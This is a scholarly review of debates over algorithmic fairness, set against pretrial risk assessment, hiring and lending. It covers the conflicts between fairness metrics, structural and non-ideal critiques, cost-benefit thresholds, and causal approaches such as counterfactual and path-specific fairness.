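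Green describes both lowering the stakes and reducing crime as escapes from the impossibility of fairness, which is only partly right. Lowering the stakes doesn't change the mathematics, and reducing crime removes the conflict only if the groups' base rates become equal. But lower base rates can still narrow the gap in false positive rates, as Chouldechova's equation shows. Take a tool with a positive predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% in both groups. At base rates of 51% and 39%, its false positive rates are 42% and 26%. If social policy halved both base rates and the tool kept the same predictive value and false negative rate, its false positive rates would be 14% and 10%. The gap would shrink from 16 percentage points to 4, although one group's base rate would still be 1.3 times the other's.

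### Green's plan for pretrial courts

Green proposes three steps for anyone worried about discrimination in a decision: diagnose the inequality, look for reforms that address it, and only then ask whether an algorithm could help. If the diagnosis reveals no social hierarchy either before or after the decision, he accepts ordinary fairness metrics.

Pretrial detention fails the first step on both counts. Racial hierarchy contributes to differences in risk, and detention deprives people of their freedom, makes conviction more likely and reduces their later employment.

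For the second step, Green's relational response is to improve access to education, welfare and affordable housing, and he cites research as evidence that each can reduce crime. He would also decriminalise conduct that legislators criminalised in order to subjugate minorities. Under the structural response, courts would detain fewer people at any level of risk and offer high-risk defendants practical support instead. Several jurisdictions have stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and according to Green they saw no increase in reoffending. That is encouraging, though it is little guide to what would happen with defendants charged with violence. Green also cites a study of randomly assigned judges in which detention prevented some crime in the short term but made defendants more likely to offend later, with no net effect.

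A survey that Narayanan (2025) describes in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* further supports the structural response. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention does so much harm that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it, and Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify such defendants. If they are right, the COMPAS dispute was about how to distribute detentions that courts mostly should not have ordered. Answers to such surveys depend heavily on how people imagine a jail they may never have seen, so the exact amount of jail time they consider as bad as a given crime is open to doubt.

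Green finds several uses for algorithms at the third step. States have used software to clear old criminal records faster. Statistical analysis helped campaigners document how police stop-and-frisk tactics affected minorities. A risk score could be used to direct defendants to support instead of jail, or it could include the harm that detention does to defendants and their neighbourhoods as well as the crime it might prevent. None of these uses requires the court to choose between equalized odds and predictive parity when deciding whom to jail.

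### Distance from an ideal world

Green complains that metrics cover too little. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, object to the reasoning behind the metrics, which they compare to ideal theory in political philosophy. An ideal theorist describes a perfectly just society and treats any gap between it and the real one as an injustice to reduce. A non-ideal theorist starts from a complaint that people have now, and asks what causes it and who should fix it. The two theorists can disagree sharply. In a perfectly just society nobody would pay attention to race, so a naive ideal theorist might tell colleges to ignore race today, which would end programmes meant to repair the effects of past discrimination.

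Fair machine learning applies the method of ideal theory on a small scale. Researchers choose an ideal, such as equal admission rates, write a formula for a model's distance from it, and adjust the model to reduce that distance. This method can't detect a wrong done equally to everyone. For example, a judge who denies parole to every prisoner without reading the files satisfies parity while violating each prisoner's rights.

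Statistical fairness metrics also leave out the causes of disparities. In US higher education, white students are under-represented relative to East Asian students and over-represented relative to Black students. Both gaps violate demographic parity. But East Asian students did well despite a history of discrimination, while discrimination explains much of the gap for Black students. A formula that treats groups symmetrically cannot capture that difference. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares two ways for police to decide where to patrol, one using historical crime data and the other using video footage. Both can produce unequal error rates, and race influences the output of both, so neither statistical nor standard causal tests of fairness distinguish them. Many people would still object more to using the crime data, because past policing helped create it.

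Ignoring causes can lead to bad repairs. One family of methods forbids a model to use gender but requires it to select men and women at equal rates. The model can comply only by favouring whatever tends to go with being a woman, down to hair length if that is in the data. Suppose a computer science department admits half of its applicants in machine learning and a quarter of those in human-computer interaction, and then adopts such a method, which admits 40% in each field:

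| Applicants (invented numbers) | Applied | Admitted before | Admitted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, machine learning | 40 | 20 | 16 |
| Women, human-computer interaction | 60 | 15 | 24 |
| Men, machine learning | 80 | 40 | 32 |
| Men, human-computer interaction | 20 | 5 | 8 |

The department used to admit 45 men and 35 women and now admits 40 of each, so it passes. But four women have lost places in the field with the fewest women, and three men have gained places in the other. Lipton and two colleagues found a similar effect with admissions data from a real computer science programme. The example counts against this family of methods more than against metrics in general, since a department that could take gender into account directly could reach the same totals by admitting more women in machine learning. But anti-discrimination law is an obstacle to this in many settings.

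Finally, a metric doesn't show who is responsible for a disparity. If schools fail a group of children and an employer later hires few of them, the gap in hiring reflects both institutions, and the error rates don't show how much of it the employer is responsible for correcting. Ideal theorists often assume that everyone else does their duty, which doesn't help an employer whose applicants have already been wronged by others. Fazelpour and Lipton interpret the impossibility proofs with this problem in mind. A decision-maker controls only its own predictions, while the groups, features and labels come from a society that many others shaped. On their reading, the proofs show that one decision-maker can't remove every disparity alone, but they don't imply that fairness is impossible.

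These critics consider fairness metrics useful for finding disparities that deserve investigation, and they don't want to abolish them. They worry about how companies use a passing result. Pymetrics, which sells hiring software, advertised its system as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" on the basis of demographic parity alone.

### Injustice without a culprit

Searching for the source of a biased result can also mislead. *Where fairness fails* (Hoffmann, 2019) compares the field with US anti-discrimination law as the legal scholar Alan Freeman described it in 1978. Courts required victims to identify a blameworthy perpetrator and a narrow chain of cause and effect, and so treated discrimination as misconduct by a few people rather than a feature of society. Computer scientists often avoid blaming individuals, but Hoffmann argues that they have merely replaced "bad actors" with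 "bad data" or "bad algorithms", and that they treat any problem they can't trace to a particular faulty part as someone else's responsibility.

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young called wrongs of this sort structural injustice, meaning disadvantage that institutions, practices and environments produce, with or without anyone's prejudice. A landlord who asks for a large deposit, an employer who wants staff with cars and a city that runs few buses may all act legally and without malice, yet together leave a person unable to get both a home and a job. Atoosa Kasirzadeh applied Young's account to fairness metrics and concluded that they omit structural injustice, because they reduce fairness to a number and do not account for how power works. Even a "fair" distribution of decisions may therefore mean little. In Hoffmann's example, two groups can have the same false positive rate, while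 the richer group has more time and money to get its wrong decisions overturned. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2025) proposes including such conditions in the measurements.

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, agree with Kasirzadeh that passing a metric doesn't prove justice. They also think fairness researchers are wrong to present metrics as formulas for a just distribution. A theory of justice sets out what each person should get. A metric tests whether a real system's mistakes fall more heavily on one group, and it doesn't have to describe a just world to do that.

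This account works well for real tools, which all make mistakes, but it has less force against Green's perfect tool. If justice means detaining exactly the people who would be rearrested, a perfect tool makes no mistakes to distribute, and Hertweck and colleagues would have nothing further to test. Green rejects that idea of justice. So the disagreement is less about metrics than about whether a person's risk, however accurately predicted, is a good enough reason to jail them.

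### When the decision is all an institution controls

A hospital choosing patients for extra care can't rebuild the housing that made some of them ill, and the firm that sold it the model has even less control over such conditions. Adjusting the decision may seem like their only option. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested how much such adjustments achieve. Many colleges buy software that predicts which students will drop out, under contracts that stop them from inspecting or changing the model. The researchers simulated those limits using 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario and tried six methods of correcting a model from outside.

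The methods moved errors from group to group without consistently reducing disparities. Small, marginalised groups remained poorly served. Two methods favoured groups that were already ahead, because the researchers' implementations used a group's size to decide whether it was disadvantaged. McConvey and colleagues call it "fairness theatre" when the metrics on a college's dashboard improve but students' burden of errors stays the same or grows. They also note that there is limited evidence that the help these systems trigger keeps students enrolled. If it doesn't, even a perfectly fair list of students to help would do little good.

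The results come from one college and a simulation, and two of the methods might have worked with a better definition of disadvantage. The study also didn't test any upstream reform, so it can't show that one would have worked better. But it does undermine the assumption that an institution with little control can at least make its own decisions fair.

Such an institution may still have more options than adjusting scores. Reducing the harm of a bad decision is often easier than reducing the inequality that came before it. A college can't equalise the schools its students attended, but it could offer tutoring to anyone who asks, so that a student the software overlooks loses less. Narayanan suggests similar changes, such as recruiting more widely before screening job applicants, or spending part of a welfare programme's modelling budget on helping more people, even if the model then becomes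 slightly worse at finding the neediest. A software supplier can do little of this, so Green's advice is most useful to whoever runs the service.

Upstream reform may also be slow or politically impossible. Green anticipates the charge of "utopian idealism" and responds with a procedure borrowed from the sociologist Erik Olin Wright. Reformers list the desirable reforms, keep those likely to work, and then pick the ones that could win support where they are. Each reform is supposed to do some good without the rest of the programme. Green concedes that this is not a precise roadmap, and that opponents can deny that any hierarchy exists.

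Narayanan, who shares much of the critique, is more pessimistic about the politics. In 2016 Amazon chose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery based on cost and efficiency, and an investigation found that Black residents were less than half as likely as white residents to live in the chosen areas. He thinks only democratic politics can settle how much of the country's history a delivery company should have to make up for, and notes that redistribution remains unpopular in the United States. In his view, fairness advocates have mostly avoided trying to change people's minds.

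It therefore matters whether small fixes get in the way of large ones. Green argues that they do, because risk assessments make preventive detention look legitimate and so hold back alternatives to it. Narayanan calls fairness work on such tools "a bandage for a bandage", but says the claim about blocking reform is hard to test. He points to a few cases in which complaints about discrimination brought changes. Amazon scrapped a gender-biased résumé screener, and British police altered a risk tool after concerns that it flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods.

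## The case for keeping formal metrics

Formal methods can supply the evidence that a complaint about a biased résumé screener needs. In *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019) share many of the critics' worries and reject the idea that technology can solve injustice by itself, but they think computational work can help people who want deep reform. It can measure a problem, force institutions to state their goals, show that a technical fix won't work, or draw attention to an old injustice.

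### Uses for people who want reform

Abebe and colleagues call measurement the "diagnostic" role, and it has well-known successes. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial facial analysis systems and found that they performed significantly worse on women and on people with darker skin. Microsoft and IBM then reported improvements to their products. Further research and campaigning led governments to question, limit or ban some uses of facial recognition.

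Abebe and colleagues see fairness metrics as tools for measuring a problem, although researchers often present them as solutions. They warn against treating the measurement as a target, and point to employers who strictly enforce the 80% rule while overlooking other kinds of discrimination. Measuring a problem also doesn't make anyone act on it, as with homelessness in the United States, the scale of which is well known.

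Computing can act as a "formalizer" because programmers need exact instructions, and writing them can expose a choice that vague language hides. Suppose a city can subsidise one of two families. The money would cut the first family's risk of eviction from 60% to 50%, and the second family's from 30% to 5%. A city that wants the fewest evictions should help the second family, but a city that wants to protect whoever is worst off should help the first. An official could promise to "help families in need" without noticing that these aims differ. In earlier work on income shocks, Abebe and others found cases where two such aims lead to exactly opposite rankings of households.

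Selbst and colleagues warn of a "formalism trap," in which a written definition ends a public argument, but Abebe and colleagues think a definition can also start one. At a bail hearing, the legal question is whether the defendant will flee or hurt someone. Some tools instead predict any missed court appointment, and people often miss appointments because they have no transport or got the time wrong. Advocates can challenge that mismatch because a developer had to specify the outcome. However, agencies may not publish their definitions, and developers tend to define a problem by the data they already have.

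The proofs that fairness metrics conflict are an example of "rebuttal", since they show that a better algorithm can't resolve the conflict. Other rebuttals involve no theorem. When US Immigration and Customs Enforcement planned to use software to assess whether visa applicants would become "positively contributing" members of society, a group of computing researchers told the agency that no method could do this reliably, and it later abandoned the plan. The risk is that criticizing a technology for not working may encourage someone to make it work. Kevin Haggerty noticed this in campaigns against surveillance cameras, where opponents complained that the cameras were ineffective, although effective ones might have worried them more.

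The fourth role, "synecdoche", is named after the figure of speech in which a part stands for the whole. Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* describes software for processing welfare claims in Indiana, ranking homeless people for housing in Los Angeles and predicting child neglect in Pennsylvania. Eubanks's real subject is poverty, and Abebe and colleagues think the book got more attention because it approached poverty through technology. Some readers will think only about the technology. Sebastian Benthall calls the AI ethics field's focus on engineers and technology companies a "moral smokescreen".

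Critics can accept nearly all of this argument. Its examples are mostly cases where something useful followed the research, and Abebe and colleagues don't try to show how often that happens or how much the research contributed. Eubanks's ethnography didn't need a fairness metric. The argument therefore supports a good deal of computer science, but its support for fairness metrics in particular comes mainly from its points about diagnosis and rebuttal.

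### Proving discrimination by people and by software

Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan helped to prove that fairness conditions conflict. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019), they later argued that discrimination should be easier to prove when an algorithm is involved than when a person decides alone.

A manager who rejects a woman may lie about the reason, or may not know it. In one experiment, researchers sent employers fictitious résumés that were identical except for the name, and white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than African-American-sounding ones. The result is strong evidence that employers discriminate, but it doesn't show which rejected applicants have a case. Comparing a firm's actual hires often doesn't show this either. If a firm has hired ten people for a job in five years, and twenty qualifications might matter,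 an investigator will struggle to find two applicants similar enough to compare.

Software leaves more evidence of how it makes decisions than a person does. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the screener, a program that scores applicants, from the trainer, the program that builds the screener from past cases. People choose the trainer's data, the outcome it predicts and the features it may use. Suppose a firm wants managers who will stay for years, and favours men because women there have tended to leave sooner. This is illegal whether a person or a program does it. An applicant's lawyer would have to prove what a human manager was thinking, but could test a program by checking whether sex was a feature, changing an applicant's details and rerunning the screener, or training a new screener on a different outcome. The lawyer could also calculate how much job performance the firm would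 lose by narrowing the hiring gap between men and women, which bears on a defence of business necessity.

Investigators can use formal metrics to detect discrimination only if firms keep their data and programs and provide access to them. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require this, and they warn that without safeguards discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. Much current practice lacks such safeguards. COMPAS is proprietary, and colleges often can't inspect the dropout-prediction software they buy.

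Even with better records, the method would have another limit. It attributes part of a hiring gap to the choices people made in building the software and the rest to disadvantages outside the decision. A court can hold someone responsible for the choices, but there is no obvious defendant for the rest. Hoffmann objected to this kind of search for a culprit. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness. If women do worse at a firm because it is hostile to them, a screener can predict their performance accurately without showing how they would do if the firm changed.

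### People, coins and rooms

Philosophers have asked whether a fair predictor has to satisfy these metrics at all. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) considers eleven criteria, including demographic parity, predictive parity and both halves of equalized odds. He argues that a fair predictor can violate all of them except calibration.

In his counterexample, each person carries a weighted coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads. Somebody assigns the people at random to two rooms, and an algorithm has to predict how each person's coin will land. It uses the number on the label as its score and predicts heads whenever that number is above 50%. No algorithm could predict better, and this one ignores which room a person is in, so it is hard to see how it could wrong anyone because of their room.

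Suppose the rooms turn out like this:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins, by chance of heads | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Expected heads (base rate) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Predicted heads, among coins that land tails (false positive rate) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Predicted tails, among coins that land heads (false negative rate) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
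| Heads, among predicted heads (positive predictive value) | 9 of 12 (75%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

Demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity all fail because the coins in Room A are further from 50%, which makes them easier to predict. The impossibility proofs can't explain the failures, since the base rates are equal.

Hedden's conclusion applies only to predictions, and he accepts that people can use a fair prediction unfairly. Selbst and colleagues could agree with that, but they would have more trouble with his set-up because it leaves out the social context they care about. Hedden stipulates that the labels are true, whereas police and courts help produce the records behind a risk score. A coin's bias also stays the same whatever happens to its owner, while a defendant's risk can change if they get help or lose a job.

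*People are not coins*, a reply by Eleonora Viganò, Corinna Hertweck and two colleagues (summarised in Hertweck 2023), questions whether conclusions about coins carry over to people. The label on a coin is information about that coin. A tool like COMPAS has no such label for a defendant, so it predicts what the defendant will do from what similar people did. Viganò and colleagues argue that judging individuals by the record of a group is a morally different practice, which may bring fairness requirements that don't apply to the coins. This seems right. It doesn't establish which metric a court must satisfy, but it means Hedden's example can't show that a court needn't satisfy any.

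Loi, Herlitz and Heidari hold that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have equal statistical prospects of benefit or harm, whatever their social group. This principle helps to locate the disagreement, because whether an algorithm satisfies it depends on which features are relevant. If the relevant feature is the coin's label, the algorithm satisfies the principle, since people with the same label get the same prediction. If it is how the coin lands, the algorithm violates the principle, because people whose coins land tails face a 30% chance of error in one room and 40% in the other. Northpointe and ProPublica disagreed in much the same way about whether to compare defendants with the same rating or defendants who went on to behave the same.

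### Metrics as evidence

Hedden allows that violating a metric can be some evidence of unfairness, and Fleisher builds a general account on that idea in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*. Developers use metrics in two ways. They test a finished system and call it unfair if it fails, which treats the metric as a necessary condition of fairness, or they train a model to satisfy the metric and call the result fair, which treats it as a sufficient condition.

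The coins are a counterexample to the test, and *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives one for the training method. A bank that wants to turn away Black applicants ignores income and credit history and scores everyone by the average default rate in their neighbourhood. Suppose it lends only to people with a risk below 10%, and in one mostly Black neighbourhood 15% of applicants of either race would default. Everyone there gets a score of 15%. The score is calibrated, but the bank refuses them all, including a resident whose full record would put the risk at 3%.

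Fleisher argues that passing or failing a metric can be evidence about fairness, and that the strength of this evidence depends on what people already know about the system and its setting. Someone who knows how the coin algorithm works learns nothing about its fairness from the gap between the rooms. With COMPAS, different base rates make unequal false positive rates likely even for a well-made tool, so the gap alone is weak evidence of a fault. Equal calibration is also weak evidence of fairness, because Fleisher notes that ordinary training often produces it without any attention to fairness. And if developers train a model to equalise error rates, equal error rates mostly show that the training worked.

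This gives sociotechnical critics much of what they asked for, since nobody can interpret the number without knowing the setting. But the argument then becomes one about background knowledge. Two experts who disagree about how police make arrests will draw different conclusions from the same gap, and calling the gap "evidence" doesn't help a judge decide which of them to believe.

### When equal error rates do harm

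Corbett-Davies and Goel make a different criticism of fairness metrics, arguing that enforcing one can hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) make the same argument in an expanded version of the paper.

The argument starts with costs and benefits. Let c be the cost of detaining a defendant and b the benefit of preventing a violent crime. If the defendant would commit such a crime with probability r, detention is worth r × b − c on average, which is positive only when r is greater than c/b. If society would accept four detentions to prevent one violent crime, then c/b is 1/4, and a court should apply the same threshold to everyone, detaining anyone whose risk is above 25%.

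When a court detains everyone above the same risk threshold, error rates depend on how risk is spread within each group. For example, two groups might each have 100 defendants, all with either a 50% or a 10% risk of committing a violent crime. Group a has 40 people at the higher risk and group b has 20, and the court detains all of them. Of the 40 people detained from group a, 20 would not have committed a violent crime. Neither would 54 of the 60 people released, so the group's false positive rate is 20 out of 74, or 27%. For group b it is 10 out of 82, or 12%.

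Now suppose the police begin to enforce minor drug laws against group a and arrest 100 more people, each with a 10% risk of committing a violent crime. The court releases all of them, and 90 commit no violent crime. Group a's false positive rate falls to 20 out of 164, or 12%, the same as group b's. The disparity is gone, but the court still detains the same 40 people and the police have arrested another 100. Corbett-Davies and Goel use a similar case to argue that a false positive rate is a poor guide to how well a group is doing. Their critics could use the same case, because the metric doesn't account for the change in policing.

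Forcing false positive rates to match also does harm. In the Broward County data, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were arrested again for a violent offence. If 25% is the right risk threshold for detention, Corbett-Davies and Goel calculated that the least harmful way to equalise false positive rates is to use thresholds of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (Their text reverses the two figures, but the argument only makes sense in this order.) The court would then jail white defendants with a risk between 17% and 25%, which is too low to justify detention. It would also release Black defendants with a risk between 25% and 31%, and the resulting crimes would mostly hurt people in those defendants' own communities.

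A developer could also equalise the false positive rates by making the predictions worse. In this analysis, the score ranked a random Black reoffender above a random Black non-reoffender 76% of the time. Blurring the differences between high-risk and low-risk Black defendants lowered their false positive rate, but by the time it matched the white rate, the score ranked such pairs correctly only 57% of the time, barely better than chance.

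Diabetes screening is a less politically charged example. One recommendation is to screen anyone whose risk of diabetes is at least 1.5%. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimate that this means screening 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans, with false positive rates of 79% and 67%. Demographic parity would require a threshold of about 2.2% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients, so some Asian patients would miss a test they should have and some white patients would have one they don't need. Hiding race from the model causes similar harm. Asian Americans have more diabetes than white Americans of the same age and body mass index, so a nominal 1.5% threshold in a race-blind model corresponds to an actual risk of about 3% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients. Corbett-Davies and colleagues extend the objection to causal fairness criteria.

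Better prediction might help disadvantaged groups more than parity would. Kleinberg and colleagues cite a simulation of pretrial decisions in New York in which an algorithm could in principle have cut the number of people in jail by 42% with no increase in crime. Black and Hispanic people, who made up nine in ten inmates, would have benefited most. In practice, judges might not follow the algorithm.

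The critics' best answer is to question the assumptions behind the single threshold. Mitchell and colleagues point out that evaluations of this kind usually judge each decision separately and count the same error as equally harmful to everyone. But refusing someone a loan for a degree does more harm than refusing one for a holiday home, and it may also affect whether a relative can repay a loan. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that detaining Black defendants may do society more harm than detaining white ones. A difference of about a quarter would be enough to raise the right threshold for Black defendants from 25% to 31%, the figure that parity required, though this argument would not justify 17% for white defendants.

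Choosing c and b is also a political decision. If the jail survey Narayanan describes is a good guide, the threshold should be so high that a court would detain almost nobody based on existing scores, and false positive rates would be close to zero for every group. Like the metrics, the calculation leaves out alternatives such as text-message reminders of court dates unless someone adds them.

Cost-benefit analysis makes people state their positions in a form that others can check, though it doesn't avoid the ethical dispute. It is most convincing for diabetes, where doctors can screen everyone who would benefit and patients mostly want the same thing. It is much less convincing for decisions about jail, where defendants bear most of the harm and other people get much of the benefit.

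### How much of the dispute remains

Hedden, Fleisher, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues reject the practice, criticized by Selbst and colleagues, of training a model to satisfy a metric and then calling it fair. Green, in turn, values statistics that expose discriminatory policing. Few writers in this literature still defend the idea that a formula defines fairness, though the makers of fairness software may suggest that it does.

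The remaining disagreement is about accurate predictions, and it could persist even if both sides agreed on every error rate. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that past discrimination contributed to the different rates of reoffending in Broward County, but they think it is misleading to call an algorithm unfair for reflecting those rates correctly. Green thinks a court that jails people based on such predictions is punishing them for that discrimination.

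Disparate impact law treats gaps between groups roughly as Fleisher recommends, as evidence that an employer has to answer. Federal agencies are retreating from it in 2026, and the EEOC plans to rescind its own rules. Workers can still sue under the Civil Rights Act, and Corbett-Davies and Goel note that some states, including Illinois and California, have broader laws. A metric may therefore still help to start a case that federal agencies would no longer bring.

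Fairness metrics may fall out of use even if people agree that they are partial tools. In *Fair Enough?*, Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023) argue that asking for a fair algorithm means almost nothing until society decides which groups to protect and which differences in treatment are justified. They recall that researchers went through much of this debate after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, while trying to measure bias in educational and employment tests. By the mid-1970s, researchers had several statistical definitions of fairness and knew that they conflicted. By the end of the decade the work had mostly stopped, probably in part because nobody could agree on the ethical and legal principles behind them.

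## How causal models bring in knowledge of disparities

If, as Fleisher argues, a fairness metric is only evidence, interpreting it requires background knowledge. Some researchers think analysts can express much of that knowledge as a causal model, an explicit account of what influences what in the situation that produced the data. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) point out in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that such methods don't rely wholly on data, because the analyst has to add knowledge of how the world works. On this view, mathematics can represent social context after all, as long as someone states how the data came about.

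### Two explanations of one gap

In autumn 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted about 44.3% of the men and 34.6% of the women who applied for graduate study. Individual departments made the decisions, and each admitted men and women at about the same rate. But a larger share of the women than of the men had applied to the most selective departments, which lowered the women's overall rate.

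*Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) uses a simplified version of this case to show that the same overall gap can arise with or without discrimination in admissions decisions. Suppose half of the women and 70% of the men apply to science departments, which admit 80% of applicants, and everyone else applies to arts departments, which admit 10%. The university then admits 45% of women and 59% of men, although no department considers gender. Now suppose that every department admits 10% of women and 24% of men. The gap is still 14 percentage points, but now the departments are discriminating. A test for demographic parity gives the same result in both cases.

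Breaking the figures down by department would tell the two cases apart. But an analyst needs to know something about how admissions work to choose department as the variable. The breakdown doesn't explain why women chose the departments they did. Peter Bickel and two colleagues, who published the Berkeley analysis in 1975, concluded that upbringing and education steered women towards crowded and poorly funded fields. Someone who agrees with them could clear the admissions committees and still think the result unfair.

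### Graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

A causal graph is a diagram in which arrows show which variables are assumed to influence which others. For a bank loan, let A be the applicant's group, J whether the applicant has a steady job, and D the bank's decision. A simple graph has three arrows:

A → J, J → D and A → D

The arrow from A to D means that the bank may treat people with the same job status differently depending on their group, without asserting that it does. Leaving an arrow out is a stronger claim, because it rules out an influence. In this graph J is a mediator, a variable through which A influences D. A confounder is associated with both A and D but doesn't lie on a causal path between them. Age would be a confounder if members of one group happened to be older and the bank preferred older borrowers.

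An equation computes each variable in the graph from the variables that point to it and from background factors, written U, which stand for everything the graph leaves out. An **intervention** replaces one of these equations with a fixed value and leaves the others alone. Setting a value this way differs from observing it. If people with steady jobs tend to be older, comparing them with everyone else mixes the effect of a job with the effect of age. Assigning steady jobs by lottery would separate the two effects, and an intervention does the same in the model.

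A **counterfactual** is a statement about what would have happened to a particular person if something had been different. Suppose an analyst assumes that a test score equals 60 + 10A + U, where A is the person's group (0 or 1) and U represents their background factors. To calculate what someone in group 0 who scored 65 would have scored in group 1, the analyst first infers that U = 5, then changes A from 0 to 1, and finally recalculates the score, which gives 75.

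Nobody can check the counterfactual value of 75, because nobody observes the same person in both groups. Different equations can fit the same data and imply different counterfactuals. Loftus and colleagues accept that the assumptions behind the equations are mostly untestable, but argue that writing them down at least exposes them to criticism. Scholars also dispute whether it makes sense to change a person's race in a model while holding the rest of the person fixed.

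### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, consider a decision fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Write X for a person's other recorded features and D(a′) for the decision after an intervention that sets the person's group to a′. A decision rule is counterfactually fair if

P(D(a′) = 1 | X = x, A = a) = P(D(a) = 1 | X = x, A = a)

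for all features x and all groups a and a′. Both sides describe the same people, those who actually belong to group a and have features x. On the left, the analyst changes their group and recalculates everything that the group influences, which may include their job, address and test scores. Fairness through unawareness only removes the group from the list of inputs. The simplest way to satisfy the counterfactual definition is to base decisions on things that the group doesn't influence, including background factors that the analyst infers from the data.

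Making a prediction fair can require using the sensitive attribute. In one of Kusner and colleagues' examples, aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race are more likely to drive red cars for other reasons, and are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by colour alone will overcharge members of that race. In a simple linear version of the example, an insurer that uses both colour and race won't, because knowing a driver's race helps it judge how strongly a red car indicates aggression.

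The definition also concerns individuals, whose treatment can be hidden by group averages. Loftus and colleagues imagine a rule under which half of all people get a positive decision only if they belong to group 1, and the other half only if they belong to group 0. Each group would get positive decisions 50% of the time, even though every decision depends on the person's group.

Green's perfect risk assessment, which satisfies equalized odds and predictive parity, can fail the test of counterfactual fairness. Suppose prejudiced employers turn away qualified members of one group, and some of them later default on loans because they have no income. A tool that predicts every default correctly isn't counterfactually fair, because its predictions depend partly on group membership. Kusner and colleagues would have a bank predict only the part of repayment that group membership doesn't cause. That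 part has the same distribution in every group by construction, so the proofs that fairness metrics conflict no longer apply. But the bank still loses money on the actual defaults, and the definition doesn't determine who should bear that loss.

Plečko and Bareinboim object that a decision can be counterfactually fair only because opposing influences cancel out. In their example, women at a company do better work than men, but an executive who favours men pays them more for work of the same quality. The two effects on salary are the same size. If a woman at this company had been a man, she would have earned the same salary, because she would have done worse work but received a premium for being male. The salaries are therefore counterfactually fair, even though the executive underpays women.

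### Allowing some paths and forbidding others

Path-specific fairness deals with this by treating each route of influence separately. An analyst forbids the sensitive attribute from affecting the decision along some paths in the graph and permits it along others. In the loan graph, a bank might have to ignore an applicant's group but be free to consider jobs, even if group membership affects who has one. The requirement is then

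P(D(a′, J(a)) = 1 | J = j, A = a) = P(D(a, J(a)) = 1 | J = j, A = a)

where J(a) is the job status the person has as a member of their actual group. On the left, the bank responds to the applicant as a member of the other group, but the applicant's job status stays as it is. Counterfactual fairness is the special case in which the analyst forbids every path.

When a graph has more mediators, the analyst must track more carefully which values to change. Loftus and colleagues imagine that gender affects a student's funding both directly and through the department the student applies to, and that only the influence through the choice of department is acceptable. To recalculate the funding, the analyst changes the student's gender but keeps the department that the student actually chose.

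Calling a path acceptable is a moral judgement, and the same path can be acceptable for one purpose and not for another. Suk (2026), in *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research*, discusses how to detect biased exam questions. A question is biased if people of equal ability do differently on it because of their group, but not if one group does better because its members have more of the ability the exam measures. The path through ability is acceptable in that analysis, but a scholarship committee might not want to accept it if bad schools caused the difference in ability.

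### Splitting a gap into three parts

Drawing an arrow for every pair of variables in a large dataset would take a great deal of knowledge. With Plečko and Bareinboim's template, the Standard Fairness Model, an analyst only has to sort the variables into four sets: the sensitive attribute A, the confounders Z, the mediators M and the outcome, which in a loan decision is D. They prove that arrows among the confounders or among the mediators make no difference to the main average effects, so the analyst can leave them out. The basic template assumes that the data include every common cause linking the sets, although extensions cover some cases where they don't. For COMPAS, Plečko and Bareinboim treat age and sex as confounders, and juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge as mediators.

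With the variables sorted, an analyst can divide the gap between two groups into three effects:

- direct = P(D(1, M(0)) = 1 | A = 0) − P(D(0) = 1 | A = 0)
- indirect = P(D(1) = 1 | A = 0) − P(D(1, M(0)) = 1 | A = 0)
- spurious = P(D(1) = 1 | A = 1) − P(D(1) = 1 | A = 0)

The direct effect is the change in group 0's approval rate if the decision-maker treated its members as group 1 but their mediators stayed the same. The indirect effect is the further change if their mediators also became what they would have been in group 1. The remaining difference comes from confounders and is called "spurious" only because the attribute doesn't cause it. The three add up to the observed gap, P(D = 1 | A = 1) − P(D = 1 | A = 0), because the intermediate approval rates cancel.

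Plečko and Bareinboim apply the method to 2018 census data on US government employees, among whom men earned about $14,000 a year more than women. They treat marital and family status, education and details of the job as mediators. The direct effect is $9,980, give or take about $1,000, and the indirect effect is $5,126. The confounders (age, race and nationality) contribute much less. Plečko and Bareinboim read the direct effect as evidence of disparate treatment, the legal term for treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. That reading depends on how complete the data are, because the direct effect also includes the influence of any difference between men's and women's work that affects pay but isn't recorded in the census.

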